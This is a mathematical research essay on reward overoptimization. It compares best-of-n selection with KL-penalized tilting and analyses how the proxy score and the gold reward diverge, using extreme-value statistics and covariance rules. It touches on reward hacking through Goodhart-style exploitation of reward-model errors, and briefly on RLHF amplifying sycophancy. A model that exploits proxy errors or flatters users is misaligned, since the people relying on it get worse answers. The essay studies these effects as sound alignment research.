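Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tilts the base policy by the score U itself. The two methods target the same policy only if U is a linear function of ln v. This requires that scores have a maximum and that the share of responses below a given score shrink exponentially with that score's distance from the maximum. For other score distributions, best-of-n and the tilted policy weight responses differently at the same KL divergence.

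### The best win rate for a given divergence

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest win rate at each level of divergence. They chose win rate over mean reward because human comparisons show only which response is better. Any increasing transformation of a reward fits the same comparisons and leaves win rate unchanged, but it changes mean reward.

The win rate is the average of v under the optimized policy. Maximizing it at a fixed divergence is therefore another KL-penalized problem, this time with v as the reward, and the solution multiplies reference probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(cv). The constant c sets the strength. Since exp(cv) averages (eᶜ − 1)/c over the reference policy, dividing by that average gives

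win rate W = eᶜ/(eᶜ − 1) − 1/c,

KL = cW − ln((eᶜ − 1)/c).

As with best-of-n, both quantities are the same for every prompt.

Best-of-2 has a win rate of W = 2/3. Solving the first equation numerically for this W gives c = 2.149, and the second equation then gives a KL divergence of 2.149 × 0.667 − ln(7.577/2.149) = 1.433 − 1.260 = 0.173 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-2 is 0.193 nats, about 12% more for the same win rate. The table gives the same comparison for larger n.

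| n | Best-of-n win rate | Best-of-n KL | Lowest KL for that win rate | Highest win rate at best-of-n's KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.173 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 | 80.4% |
| 16 | 94.12% | 1.835 | 1.833 | 94.13% |

The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where it is just under one percentage point. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal.

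The small loss at n = 2 comes from the low quantiles. Best-of-2 multiplies probabilities by 2v, which runs from 0 to 2, while the factor for the optimal policy with the same win rate runs from 0.28 to 2.43. Some of best-of-2's divergence comes from nearly eliminating the worst responses, which raises the win rate less than the same divergence could elsewhere. At larger n, both policies put almost no probability on low quantiles. Near v = 1, ln v is almost equal to v − 1, so tilting by either gives almost the same policy, and the matching value of c is close to n + 1.

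Some forms of selection need a larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same win rate. In one, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, a developer keeps sampling until a response scores above a fixed threshold. If a share w of reference responses exceed the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average, has a divergence of ln(1/w), and wins with probability 1 − w/2. To match best-of-2's win rate of 2/3, w must also be 2/3. The divergence is then 0.405 nats, more than twice that of best-of-2, but the method needs only 1.5 draws on average instead of 2. A developer limited by compute rather than by divergence might reasonably prefer the threshold.

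The optimality result also depends on win rate being the right goal. Win rate counts a narrow win as much as a large one, which Gui and colleagues acknowledge is inappropriate for rewards with a meaningful scale. If the goal is mean proxy reward, the best policy at a given divergence is by definition the tilt by exp(λU). How close best-of-n comes to that policy depends on the distribution of scores.

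### Proxy win rate and gold reward

All of these win rates use the same score that selected the response, so they would be the same for any scoring rule without ties. Consider best-of-64 with three proxies: the gold reward, the gold reward with its sign reversed, and an arbitrary fixed number assigned to each response. Each policy has a win rate of 64/65, or 98.5%, by its own proxy and a KL divergence of 3.17 nats. By gold reward, the first policy wins 98.5% of the time, the second 1.5%, and the third about 50%.

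The two win rates can also move in opposite directions. Counting ties as half a win, raising n from 3 to 16 in the earlier example with a refusal, a correct answer and an overrated wrong answer increases the proxy win rate from 71% to 90% but lowers the gold win rate from 60% to 39%.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Human raters preferred its best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, whereas the formula gives a win rate of 98.5% when the reward model is the judge. Errors in the reward model may not explain the whole difference, because people disagree about which answer is better, and that alone would pull the rate towards 50%.

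Best-of-n is therefore near-optimal in how little KL divergence it needs to raise the proxy. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* starts from the dependence on proxy quality and analyses it using soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n samples, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen. For ordinary best-of-n, expected gold reward is the average of m, now written as a function of the quantile v, under the density n vⁿ⁻¹.

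Nakano and colleagues describe an efficient way to do this averaging from data. The obvious method draws n fresh responses for every estimate, so that one estimate for each n from 1 to 64 would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 draws per question. They instead draw N responses once, sort them by proxy score from lowest to highest, and average the gold score of the winner over every possible subset of size n. The response in position i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

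C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. For large N they approach the density n vⁿ⁻¹, with i/N as the quantile. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, so a single batch of samples yields the whole curve, and Gao and colleagues used it for theirs.

Such a curve is less reliable at large n than at small n. At small n, the estimate averages over many responses to each question, but at n = N it uses only the gold score of the top-scoring response to each question. Reliability also depends on the choice of gold score. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparison data, and found that it predicted human preference well up to n = 64. They expected it to be too optimistic at larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit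 the second model's errors as well.

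## How fast the best proxy score grows with n

The KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n depend only on n, but the proxy score it reaches also depends on how quickly high scores become rare in the upper tail of the proxy's score distribution.

### Three limit laws

Let the rarity of a response be t = −ln(1 − v), where v is its quantile, so that 1 − v is the share of reference responses that outscore it. A response at the 99th percentile has a rarity of 4.6. Under the reference policy, t exceeds s with probability e⁻ˢ, whatever the proxy, so it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The best of n draws has a rarity below ln n + x only if all n draws do, which has probability

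(1 − e⁻ˣ/n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−e⁻ˣ) for large n.

The right-hand side no longer contains n. It is the Gumbel distribution, which is right-skewed with mean 0.58 and standard deviation 1.28. The winner's rarity is therefore about ln n plus Gumbel noise. Since KL ≈ ln n − 1, the average rarity is about KL + 1.58, so it rises by about one unit with each extra nat of KL.

A score distribution then gives the score as a function of rarity t. If the score equals t, it is exponentially distributed, and the best score grows linearly in KL. Gaussian scores grow roughly like √(2t) in the upper tail. If the score is exp(t/a), it has a Pareto distribution, exceeding u with probability u⁻ᵃ, and the best score grows exponentially in KL. If the score is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, it is uniform between 0 and 1, and the best score approaches 1.

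| Score distribution | Limit law | Mean best score in terms of KL | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | Gumbel | KL + 1.58 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | Gumbel | roughly √(2KL) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | Fréchet | 2.92 exp(KL/2) | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | Weibull | 1 − 0.37 exp(−KL) | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

The second column refers to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maximum of n independent draws can be shifted and rescaled so that its distribution converges as n grows, without collapsing to a single point, the limit must be a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution. Power-law tails give the Fréchet law. Scores with an upper bound give the Weibull law if their tail shrinks as a power of the distance to the bound. The Gumbel law covers most tails that shrink faster than any power. *Revisit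 on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) traces the result from Fisher and Tippett's work of 1928 to Gnedenko's rigorous conditions of 1943.

The limit law does not determine the growth rate. Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler (2020), in *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics*, consider tails that fall roughly like exp(−Cu^ν). All of these have the Gumbel limit, but the best score grows like (ln n / C)^(1/ν), and so like KL^(1/ν). It grows like the square root of KL when ν = 2, as for a Gaussian, and like the square of KL when ν = 1/2, where the tail is heavy by the usual definition even though the limit is still Gumbel.

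When scores are bounded, how fast the best score approaches the ceiling depends on the density of responses near the ceiling. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a case in which a numerical answer's score is minus its squared distance from a target, so the ceiling is 0. The closest of n answers lies at a distance proportional to 1/n from the target, so its score is below the ceiling by an amount proportional to 1/n², or exp(−2KL).

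### Gaussian scores at practical n

Most models of overoptimization assume Gaussian scores. To see where √(2 log n) comes from, find the score b that one draw in n exceeds on average. For large b, a standard Gaussian exceeds b with probability of about exp(−b²/2)/(b√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

b² ≈ 2 ln n − 2 ln b − ln(2π).

Dropping the last two terms leaves b ≈ √(2 ln n), or σ√(2 ln n) for scores with standard deviation σ. The dropped terms are not small at practical n. For n = 1,000, b is 3.09, but √(2 ln n) is 3.72.

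| n | KL (nats) | Mean best score | √(2KL) | √(2 log n) | Gumbel approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 4.69 | 4.29 |

The formula √(2 log n) predicts a best score of 3.72 for 1,000 samples, but best-of-n needs about 6,000 to reach it, so a modest error in score can correspond to a large error in the number of samples. The formula √(2KL) is closer because KL is about one nat less than log n, but it still overshoots by about 0.2 from n = 100 to n = 60,000. When scores are Gaussian, √(2KL) is also an upper limit for any policy.

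Dividing the mean best score by d = √KL gives 1.30, 1.32, 1.33 and 1.35 for the four rows. So if scores are Gaussian, the mean best score plotted against d is a nearly straight line that bends very slightly upwards. The proxy scores that Gao and colleagues measured bend slightly downwards. Tails somewhat thinner than a Gaussian's (ν above 2) would produce that bend. Repeated responses among the n samples would too, because the standard formula then overstates the divergence at large n. The curves alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

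Scores for a single prompt may also follow a mixture of distributions. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, scored 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems and found that the scores for each problem formed two humps, which they fitted with two Gaussians. In theory, the best score comes from the wider Gaussian once n is large enough. If that Gaussian accounts for a fraction w of the responses, the best of n scores then behaves like the best of wn draws from it alone.

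The required n can be impractically large. For example, suppose 90% of scores come from a component with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other 10% from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At n = 1,000, the best score from the narrow component averages 3.6 and the best from the wide one averages 2.5. The wide component's average best score overtakes the narrow one's only when n passes a million.

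### Slow convergence to the Gumbel law

The last column of the Gaussian table uses the textbook shift and scale for normal maxima. It adds the Gumbel mean, divided by √(2 log n), to a location of

√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)).

The result is too high by 0.09 at n = 10 and by 0.03 at n = 1,000. This is tolerable for the mean, but the remaining error shrinks very slowly. The limit would be exact if the score were a linear function of rarity over the few units of t where winners fall. For a Gaussian this function is curved, and its curvature over a fixed range shrinks only as ln n grows, which doubles when n goes from a thousand to a million.

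Hall proved in 1979 that for Gaussian scores the gap between the true and limiting cumulative probabilities cannot shrink faster than 1/log n, whatever shift and scale one uses. His upper bound on the gap, 3/log n, is above 1 for n up to 20, so it is uninformative there. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet computed the actual gap in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013). With Hall's shift and scale, the largest gap is about 5.3 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 1.5 points at n = 10 billion. Their own choice of shift and scale reduces it to 1.5 points at n = 1,000.

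For the textbook constants, Lei and colleagues derive an exact asymptotic rate for the error, (log log n)²/(16e log n). This expression increases until n is about 1,600, and at n = 1,000,000 it is still only 8% below its peak. It therefore describes the error only for extremely large n, well beyond ordinary sample sizes.

If the distribution is known to be Gaussian, we can predict the mean best score without using the limit. Gwern compared several approximations and recommends computing the values by numerical integration and storing them in a table. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate the mean by the Gaussian quantile at 0.5264^(1/n), which gives 1.54, 2.49 and 3.22 for n = 10, 100 and 1,000.

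The textbook formula for the location of the maximum is much less accurate for other tails in the Gumbel class. Zarfaty and colleagues compared it with the exact value and found that the error stays above a tenth of the distribution's width until n is about 10⁶⁰ for ν = 1/2 and about 10⁴³ for ν = 5. Solving the tail equation directly, instead of expanding it in logarithms of n, lowers these thresholds to about 2,800 and 36,000. Convergence to the Fréchet and Weibull laws is much faster because a simple transformation makes the underlying scores exponential. For example, the logarithm of a Pareto score is exactly exponential.

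### Predicting the best score from a few samples

A developer could estimate the best-of-1,000 score on a prompt from a smaller sample by fitting the upper tail of the score distribution. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, do this by assuming that the top fraction α of scores (20% in their experiments) follows a Gaussian curve exactly, while the rest of the distribution can have any shape.

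Their procedure draws m responses and keeps the top α/2, or 10%, of the scores. The top tenth of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has mean μ + 1.755σ and standard deviation 0.411σ. The procedure therefore estimates σ by dividing the standard deviation of the kept scores by 0.411, then estimates μ by subtracting 1.755σ from their mean. It predicts the best score of N draws as μ plus σ times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws, which is 3.24 for N = 1,000.

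They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

√(log N · log(1/δ) / m) + (1 − α/2)ᴺ,

provided that m is at least another constant times log(1/δ). The first term comes from estimating μ and σ from m samples. It grows slowly with N, so predicting for a million draws instead of a thousand raises it by only 41%. The second term bounds the error from the non-Gaussian part of the distribution, which matters only if none of the N draws reaches the fitted tail. With α = 0.2 and N = 100, it is already below 0.00003.

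The theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks but no error bar for a particular prompt, because it doesn't give values for its constants, which depend on α, σ and the spread of the scores. It also assumes that the Gaussian tail continues indefinitely. This cannot be checked with a small sample, and the prediction would fail if the scores had a ceiling or a power-law tail beyond the sampled range.

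The evidence for the tail assumption is encouraging but narrow. Li and colleagues collected 5,000 scores for each of two partial solutions that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for a competition mathematics problem. A Gaussian fitted to the top 20% of scores had an R² of 0.9957 for one partial solution and 0.9989 for the other, compared with 0.9851 and 0.9707 for a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. Histograms for nine more partial solutions looked similar. These R² values measure how well the curve fits scores already collected, and fitting those is easier than predicting a maximum from a few dozen scores.

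In their search experiments, m ranges from 20 to 65, so the top 10% contains two to about seven scores. At N = 1,000, the prediction equals the mean of those scores plus 3.6 times their standard deviation. By this arithmetic, underestimating that standard deviation by 30% lowers the prediction by 0.45σ, which is the difference between best-of-1,000 and best-of-230.

The search experiments test whether the predictions are useful but don't measure their accuracy. The algorithm starts several solutions, predicts the best score each could reach, and spends the remaining samples on the most promising one. It reached higher total scores than best-of-N with the same number of samples. It also beat a version that chose by average score (91.2 to 61.5 at N = 500), so the tail estimates seem to contain useful information. But this search only needs to rank the partial solutions correctly, so it could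 work just as well if the predictions were all too high or too low.

The size of the gain is also unclear because the paper's figures conflict. For the 1-billion-parameter model on the same exam, the best-of-N total is 119.8 at N = 700 in one passage and 92.9 at N = 1,000 in another, although more samples should raise the total.

### The same selections on different scales

All these results concern the proxy score. Li and colleagues measured success by the reward model's own scores and left imperfect reward models to future work.

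Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the proxy scores, so it can return the same responses whether the best score grows quickly or slowly with n. The four rows of the first table could describe a single proxy on four scales, since each score is an increasing function of rarity. At n = 1,000, the mean best score is 7.49, 3.24, 56.1 or 0.999, depending on the scale, but best-of-n returns the same responses with the same gold reward on all four. A heavy-tailed proxy score therefore does not by itself indicate a problem for best-of-n. Predicting gold reward also requires m(u), the average gold reward at each score, measured on the same scale.

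Estimating m(u) where it matters is harder than extrapolating the score. Half of all best-of-1,000 winners come from the top 0.07% of responses, and a sample of 65 has only about a 4% chance of including even one of those. Gold labels for the whole sample would usually not measure m(u) there. A smooth curve fitted to the proxy scores does not help, because it cannot show whether the highest scores come from good responses or from errors. One way to add that information is to model the two groups separately. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) does this by applying the three limit laws to correct and incorrect answers.

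## Exponential tilting as a model of KL-regularized training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between them, so it needs its own model. The standard model assumes that training reaches the exact maximum of the penalized objective, E_π[U] − (1/λ) KL(π‖π₀). Proxy reward, gold reward and divergence are then functions of λ.

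### The exact optimum

Let ψ(λ) = ln E₀[exp(λU)], the logarithm of the total that the reweighted probabilities add up to before rescaling. The tilted policy is π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp(λU(y) − ψ(λ)), so for any policy π,

ln(π/π₀) = ln(π/π_λ) + λU − ψ(λ).

Averaging both sides under π and rearranging gives

E_π[U] − (1/λ) KL(π‖π₀) = ψ(λ)/λ − (1/λ) KL(π‖π_λ).

The left-hand side is the objective, and only the last term on the right depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only between identical policies, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer, and the maximum is ψ(λ)/λ.

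The earlier three-response case had a refusal, a correct answer and a wrong answer, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, ψ is ln 2.326 = 0.844. Best-of-3 reaches an objective value of 0.800, and the shortfall of 0.044 is exactly the KL divergence of the best-of-3 policy from the tilted policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(λU) is the likelihood of the evidence that a response is good. If we shift the proxy rewards so that the highest is 0, we can treat exp(λU) as the probability that a judge approves a response. With λ = 1, the judge approves 13.5% of refusals, 36.8% of correct answers and 100% of wrong answers. Sampling from the reference policy until the judge approves a response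 reproduces the tilted probabilities exactly.

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* treats this policy as the limit of the tilt as λ grows, provided rewards are bounded. In the three-response case, this policy always gives the wrong answer.

A developer may prefer to cap the divergence from the reference policy instead of penalizing it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the solution is again a tilt, with λ chosen so that the divergence equals the cap. They also prove that any policy within the cap whose mean proxy reward is within ε of the best possible has a divergence of at most λε from the tilt. For example, best-of-3 has a divergence of 0.346 nats from the reference policy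 and a mean proxy reward of 1.146. The tilt with the same divergence has λ = 1.157 and a mean proxy reward of 1.184, so best-of-3 has a divergence of at most 1.157 × 0.038 = 0.044 nats from the tilt.

Even this small a divergence allows a large gap in gold reward between the two methods (0.457 against 0.604). For gold rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference to the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.148 here. The actual difference is 0.147, so near-optimal proxy reward is weak evidence about gold reward.

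### Proxy reward and divergence from one function

A single rule gives most of the results that follow. Raising λ slightly changes the weight exp(λU − ψ(λ)) in proportion to U − ψ′(λ). Since the weights must still average to 1, ψ′(λ) has to be the mean proxy reward under the tilted policy. So for any quantity f that depends on the response,

d/dλ E_λ[f] = E_λ[f (U − E_λ[U])] = Cov_λ(f, U),

where the subscript λ marks averages under the tilted policy. With f = U, the mean proxy reward grows at a rate equal to its own variance, ψ″(λ).

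The divergence is the average of ln(π_λ/π₀) = λU − ψ(λ), so

KL = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to λ is ψ′ + λψ″ − ψ′ = λψ″. Proxy reward grows at rate ψ″, so the slope of proxy reward against KL is 1/λ, and the curve flattens as λ rises. At a given λ, training increases the divergence until another nat would add less than 1/λ to proxy reward.

Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ give ψ(λ) = λμ + λ²σ²/2. The mean proxy reward is then μ + λσ² and the KL is λ²σ²/2. Eliminating λ gives

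proxy gain = σ√(2KL) = 1.41 σd.

With σ = 1, a gain of 1 requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats and a gain of 4 requires 8 nats. Korbak and colleagues list as a limitation that their Bayesian account does not explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found reward to be roughly linear in √KL during training. Gaussian scores would produce this relationship if training followed the tilts, but other score distributions also produce a nearly linear one when KL is small.

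Tilting shifts a Gaussian upwards without changing its standard deviation, whereas best-of-n also narrows it. Best-of-1,000 has a mean of 3.24σ and a standard deviation of about 0.35σ. The tilt with the same mean still has a standard deviation of σ, and its KL divergence is 5.25 nats instead of 5.91. Faria and Smith approximate best-of-n by a tilt with λ of about 3.1/σ at n = 1,000. This roughly matches the centre of the distribution but not its spread, which affects gold reward when m(u) is curved.

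### Where gold reward peaks

With f = V, the same rule gives

d/dλ E_λ[V] = Cov_λ(U, V).

Gold reward rises with λ as long as score and gold reward have positive covariance across the tilted policy's responses. It has a smooth interior peak where this covariance changes from positive to negative. KL and d both increase with λ, so gold reward peaks at the same policy whether it is plotted against KL or d.

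In the three-response case, the covariance simplifies to the probability of the correct answer times the difference between the probabilities of the refusal and the wrong answer.

| λ | Refusal | Correct (= gold reward) | Wrong | Mean proxy reward | KL (nats) | Cov(U, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | 0.379 | 0.452 | 0.169 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
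| 0.805 | 0.264 | 0.472 | 0.264 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 1.10 | 0.26 | −0.048 |
| 1.609 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 1.40 | 0.64 | −0.160 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.164 | 0.825 | 1.82 | 1.56 | −0.134 |

The covariance reaches zero when the refusal and the wrong answer are equally likely, so 0.5 = 0.1 exp(2λ) and λ = ½ ln 5 = 0.805. Up to that point, the correct answer gains more probability from the refusal than it loses to the wrong answer.

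The ratio Cov_λ(U, V)/Var_λ(U) gives the gold reward gained per unit of extra proxy reward. It is also the slope of a regression of gold on proxy reward among the tilted policy's responses. In the example, it starts at 0.16/0.44 = 0.36 and reaches 0 at the peak, where any further proxy gain is entirely error. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) derives the same pair of covariances, but for a tilt over prompts with the decision rule held fixed. He concludes that when the proxy covariance is positive and the true covariance is zero or negative, the proxy value rises while the true value stalls or falls.

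The covariance under the reference policy determines only how the curve begins. For the total change, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that

E_λ[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, exp(λU)) / E₀[exp(λU)].

They apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but V can be any bounded quantity. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) expresses the same result as a covariance between true reward and the ratio of new to old probabilities.

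If V is either 0 or 1, tilting raises the mean of V when the average of exp(λU) is larger among responses with V = 1 than among those with V = 0, and lowers it when that average is smaller. In the three-response case, correct answers have a mean proxy reward of 1 and the others a mean of 0.33, so weak optimization helps. At λ = ln 5 = 1.609, the average of exp(λU) is exactly 5 in both groups, so the gain has disappeared. The rare wrong answer adds little to its group's mean score but accounts for most of its group's average exp(λU). Shapira and colleagues warn of this reversal, in which a few rare responses with very high rewards eventually determine the direction of change.

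A developer could estimate the later covariances by weighting reference samples by exp(λU), but the estimates soon become unreliable as λ grows. For Gaussian scores, N weighted samples are roughly as informative as N exp(−2KL) ordinary ones. At a KL of 3 nats, 1,000 weighted samples are only as informative as two or three ordinary ones.

By the covariance rule, expected gold reward can fall under tilting only if m(u), the average gold reward at proxy score u, decreases somewhere. Best-of-n has the same requirement. Tilting doesn't change the mix of responses at each score, so Cov_λ(U, V) equals Cov_λ(U, m(U)), which cannot be negative if m(u) never decreases.

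### Error that is independent of gold reward

Suppose that under the reference policy the error X is independent of gold reward V, and that the exponential moments E₀[exp(λX)] and E₀[exp(λV)] are finite, which heavy-tailed error rules out. Since U = V + X, the weight splits into a product:

exp(λU) = exp(λV) exp(λX).

Because V and X are independent, we can average the two factors separately, so ψ(λ) = ψ_V(λ) + ψ_X(λ), where ψ_V and ψ_X are the same function computed for V and for X. Under the tilted policy, V and X remain independent, and each has the distribution it would have if we tilted by it alone. Mean gold reward is therefore ψ_V′(λ), the same value we would get by optimizing the gold reward itself at the same λ. Its derivative is Var_λ(V), which is never negative, so mean gold reward never falls as λ increases.

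When error is independent of gold reward, the KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one from selecting for gold reward and one from selecting for error. The second part does not raise gold reward. In an invented example, gold reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the error is 3 for one response in ten and 0 for the rest. At λ = 1, mean gold reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.73, and the KL divergence is 1.12 nats, of which 1.00 comes from selecting for error. At λ = 3, mean gold reward is 0.95 and the KL divergence is 2.79 nats.

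With best-of-n, by contrast, the gold reward in the same example rises to 0.80 at n = 4, falls to 0.74 at n = 13, and then climbs towards 1. The possible proxy scores are 0, 1, 3 and 4, with gold rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Between n = 4 and n = 13, the probability of selecting a response that scores 1 falls faster than the probability of selecting one that scores 4 rises. Tilting multiplies the odds of good against bad responses by exp(λ) whether the error is 0 or 3, so its gold reward keeps rising as λ increases, even though m(u) goes up and down.

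Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state a related theorem: with independent, light-tailed error and unbounded gold reward, expected gold reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. The last step of their printed proof assumes the limit that it is meant to establish, but the factorization gives a direct argument. Because the KL spent on gold reward cannot be negative, ψ_V′(λ) is at least ψ_V(λ)/λ. For any level a, this gives

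E_λ[V] ≥ a + ln P₀(V ≥ a) / λ.

If one reference response in a million has a gold reward of at least a, the tilted policy's mean gold reward is at least a − 13.8/λ. As λ grows, the mean eventually exceeds any level that the reference policy can exceed. This argument requires finite exponential moments at every λ, a stronger condition than light tails. An exponentially distributed error with mean 1 has light tails, but its tilt exists only for λ below 1.

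Kwa and colleagues infer that the declines measured by Gao and colleagues come from dependence between error and gold reward. By the covariance rule, gold reward falls only when Cov_λ(U, V) = Var_λ(V) + Cov_λ(X, V) is negative, which requires the covariance of error with gold reward to be more negative than −Var_λ(V). Among the responses that the policy produces, error must therefore fall by more than one unit on average for each extra unit of gold reward, so a mild tendency to overrate bad responses is not enough to cause a decline.

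The variance of the error also determines how far the policy tilted by proxy reward is from the policy tilted by true reward. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) derives the divergence between policies tilted by two rewards as an integral of the variance of the difference between those rewards. An error that is the same for every response has zero variance, so it causes no divergence. In the three-response case at λ = 1, the policy tilted by proxy reward is 0.31 nats from the policy tilted by gold reward, which is more than its 0.26 nats from the reference policy.

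### The start of the curve

For small λ, gold reward changes by about λ Cov₀(U, V). The KL is about λ²σ²/2, where σ is now the standard deviation of any proxy score distribution with finite exponential moments, so d is about λσ/√2. The slope of gold reward in d at the origin is therefore

√2 Cov₀(U, V)/σ = √2 × (correlation of U and V) × (standard deviation of V).

The slope at the origin is finite and cannot exceed 1.41 when gold reward has a variance of 1. In the three-response case, it is 0.34. The reinforcement learning formula d(α − β log d) has an infinite slope at the origin, so it cannot describe exact tilts there. With the earlier illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gain per unit of d exceeds 1.41 at every divergence below 0.13 nats.

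Extending the expansion by one term gives d(α − βd), the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, though β can have either sign. In the three-response case, the moments of the reference policy give α = 0.34 and β = 0.36 (this calculation is not from the literature). With these values, the formula predicts a peak gain of 0.081 at 0.22 nats, while the true peak is 0.072 at 0.17 nats. Any smooth tilt curve starts this way, which is one more reason not to infer a mechanism from a good fit.

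### One prompt at a time, with no training

All these formulas describe the exact optimum over all probability distributions. Korbak and colleagues point out that a given network may be unable to represent that optimum. They distinguish the failure of choosing the wrong target distribution from the failure to approximate the right one. The tilting model covers only the first, and trained policies can differ from the optimum in ways that also affect gold reward.

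The model also contains no training steps. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their main reinforcement learning runs, so the exact optimum of those runs was a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. Their curves show intermediate policies on the way to that optimum, and the derivation doesn't imply that those policies are tilts.

The derivation treats each prompt separately, but developers train one network on many prompts with one penalty. Even a network that reached the optimum on every prompt would diverge more on some prompts than on others. With Gaussian scores and λ = 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats on a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 2 nats on one whose scores have a standard deviation of 2. Average gold reward peaks when the covariance averaged over prompts reaches zero, and by then gold reward may already be falling on many prompts.

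Faria and Smith argue that a network trained on many prompts sacrifices accuracy on individual ones, so they sample from the tilt for a single prompt instead. Their method, QAlign, picks a random position in the current response and has the reference model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts the new version with a probability that depends on the change in proxy reward and on the lengths of both versions. Repeating this brings the samples closer to a tilt with fixed λ, so extra compute improves the approximation without increasing the optimization strength. In their experiments, best-of-n eventually got worse with more compute, but QAlign did not. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tilting, because QAlign chooses its final answer by a vote among the samples or by their similarity to one another.

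## Why jointly Gaussian rewards never produce a decline

Under best-of-n and exponential tilting, gold reward can fall only if m(u), the average gold reward at proxy score u, falls somewhere. In the most common statistical model of a noisy proxy, proxy and gold reward are jointly Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning every weighted sum of the two is normally distributed. This makes m(u) a straight line, so gold reward cannot rise and then fall.

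### A fixed fraction of the proxy gain

Let b = Cov(U, V)/Var(U), and write gold reward as bU plus a remainder, W = V − bU. The covariance of W with U is Cov(U, V) − b Var(U) = 0. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so W has the same average at every proxy score. Therefore

m(u) = E₀[V] + b(u − E₀[U]).

Any method that reweights responses by proxy score alone averages this line over the scores it selects, which gives

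gold gain = b × proxy gain.

If the error X is independent of gold reward, Cov(U, V) is Var(V) and Var(U) is Var(V) + Var(X), so

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is regression to the mean. A high proxy score is partly quality and partly error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, b is one half, and if gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, proxy scores have one of √2. The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the proxy gain is 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 and the gold gain is half that, 2.29. The table gives the gains at n = 1,000 for other amounts of error, in gold standard deviations.

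| Var(X)/Var(V) | Correlation of U and V | b | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

More error raises the proxy gain and lowers the gold gain. The gold gain is always the correlation times 3.24, where 3.24 is the gain from selecting on gold reward directly.

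For exact tilts, the gold gain in these units is 1.41 × correlation × d, so β = 0 in the fitted form d(α − βd). For best-of-n, the mean best score curves very slightly upwards as a function of d, so a fit would give a slightly negative β. Gao and colleagues measured a positive β.

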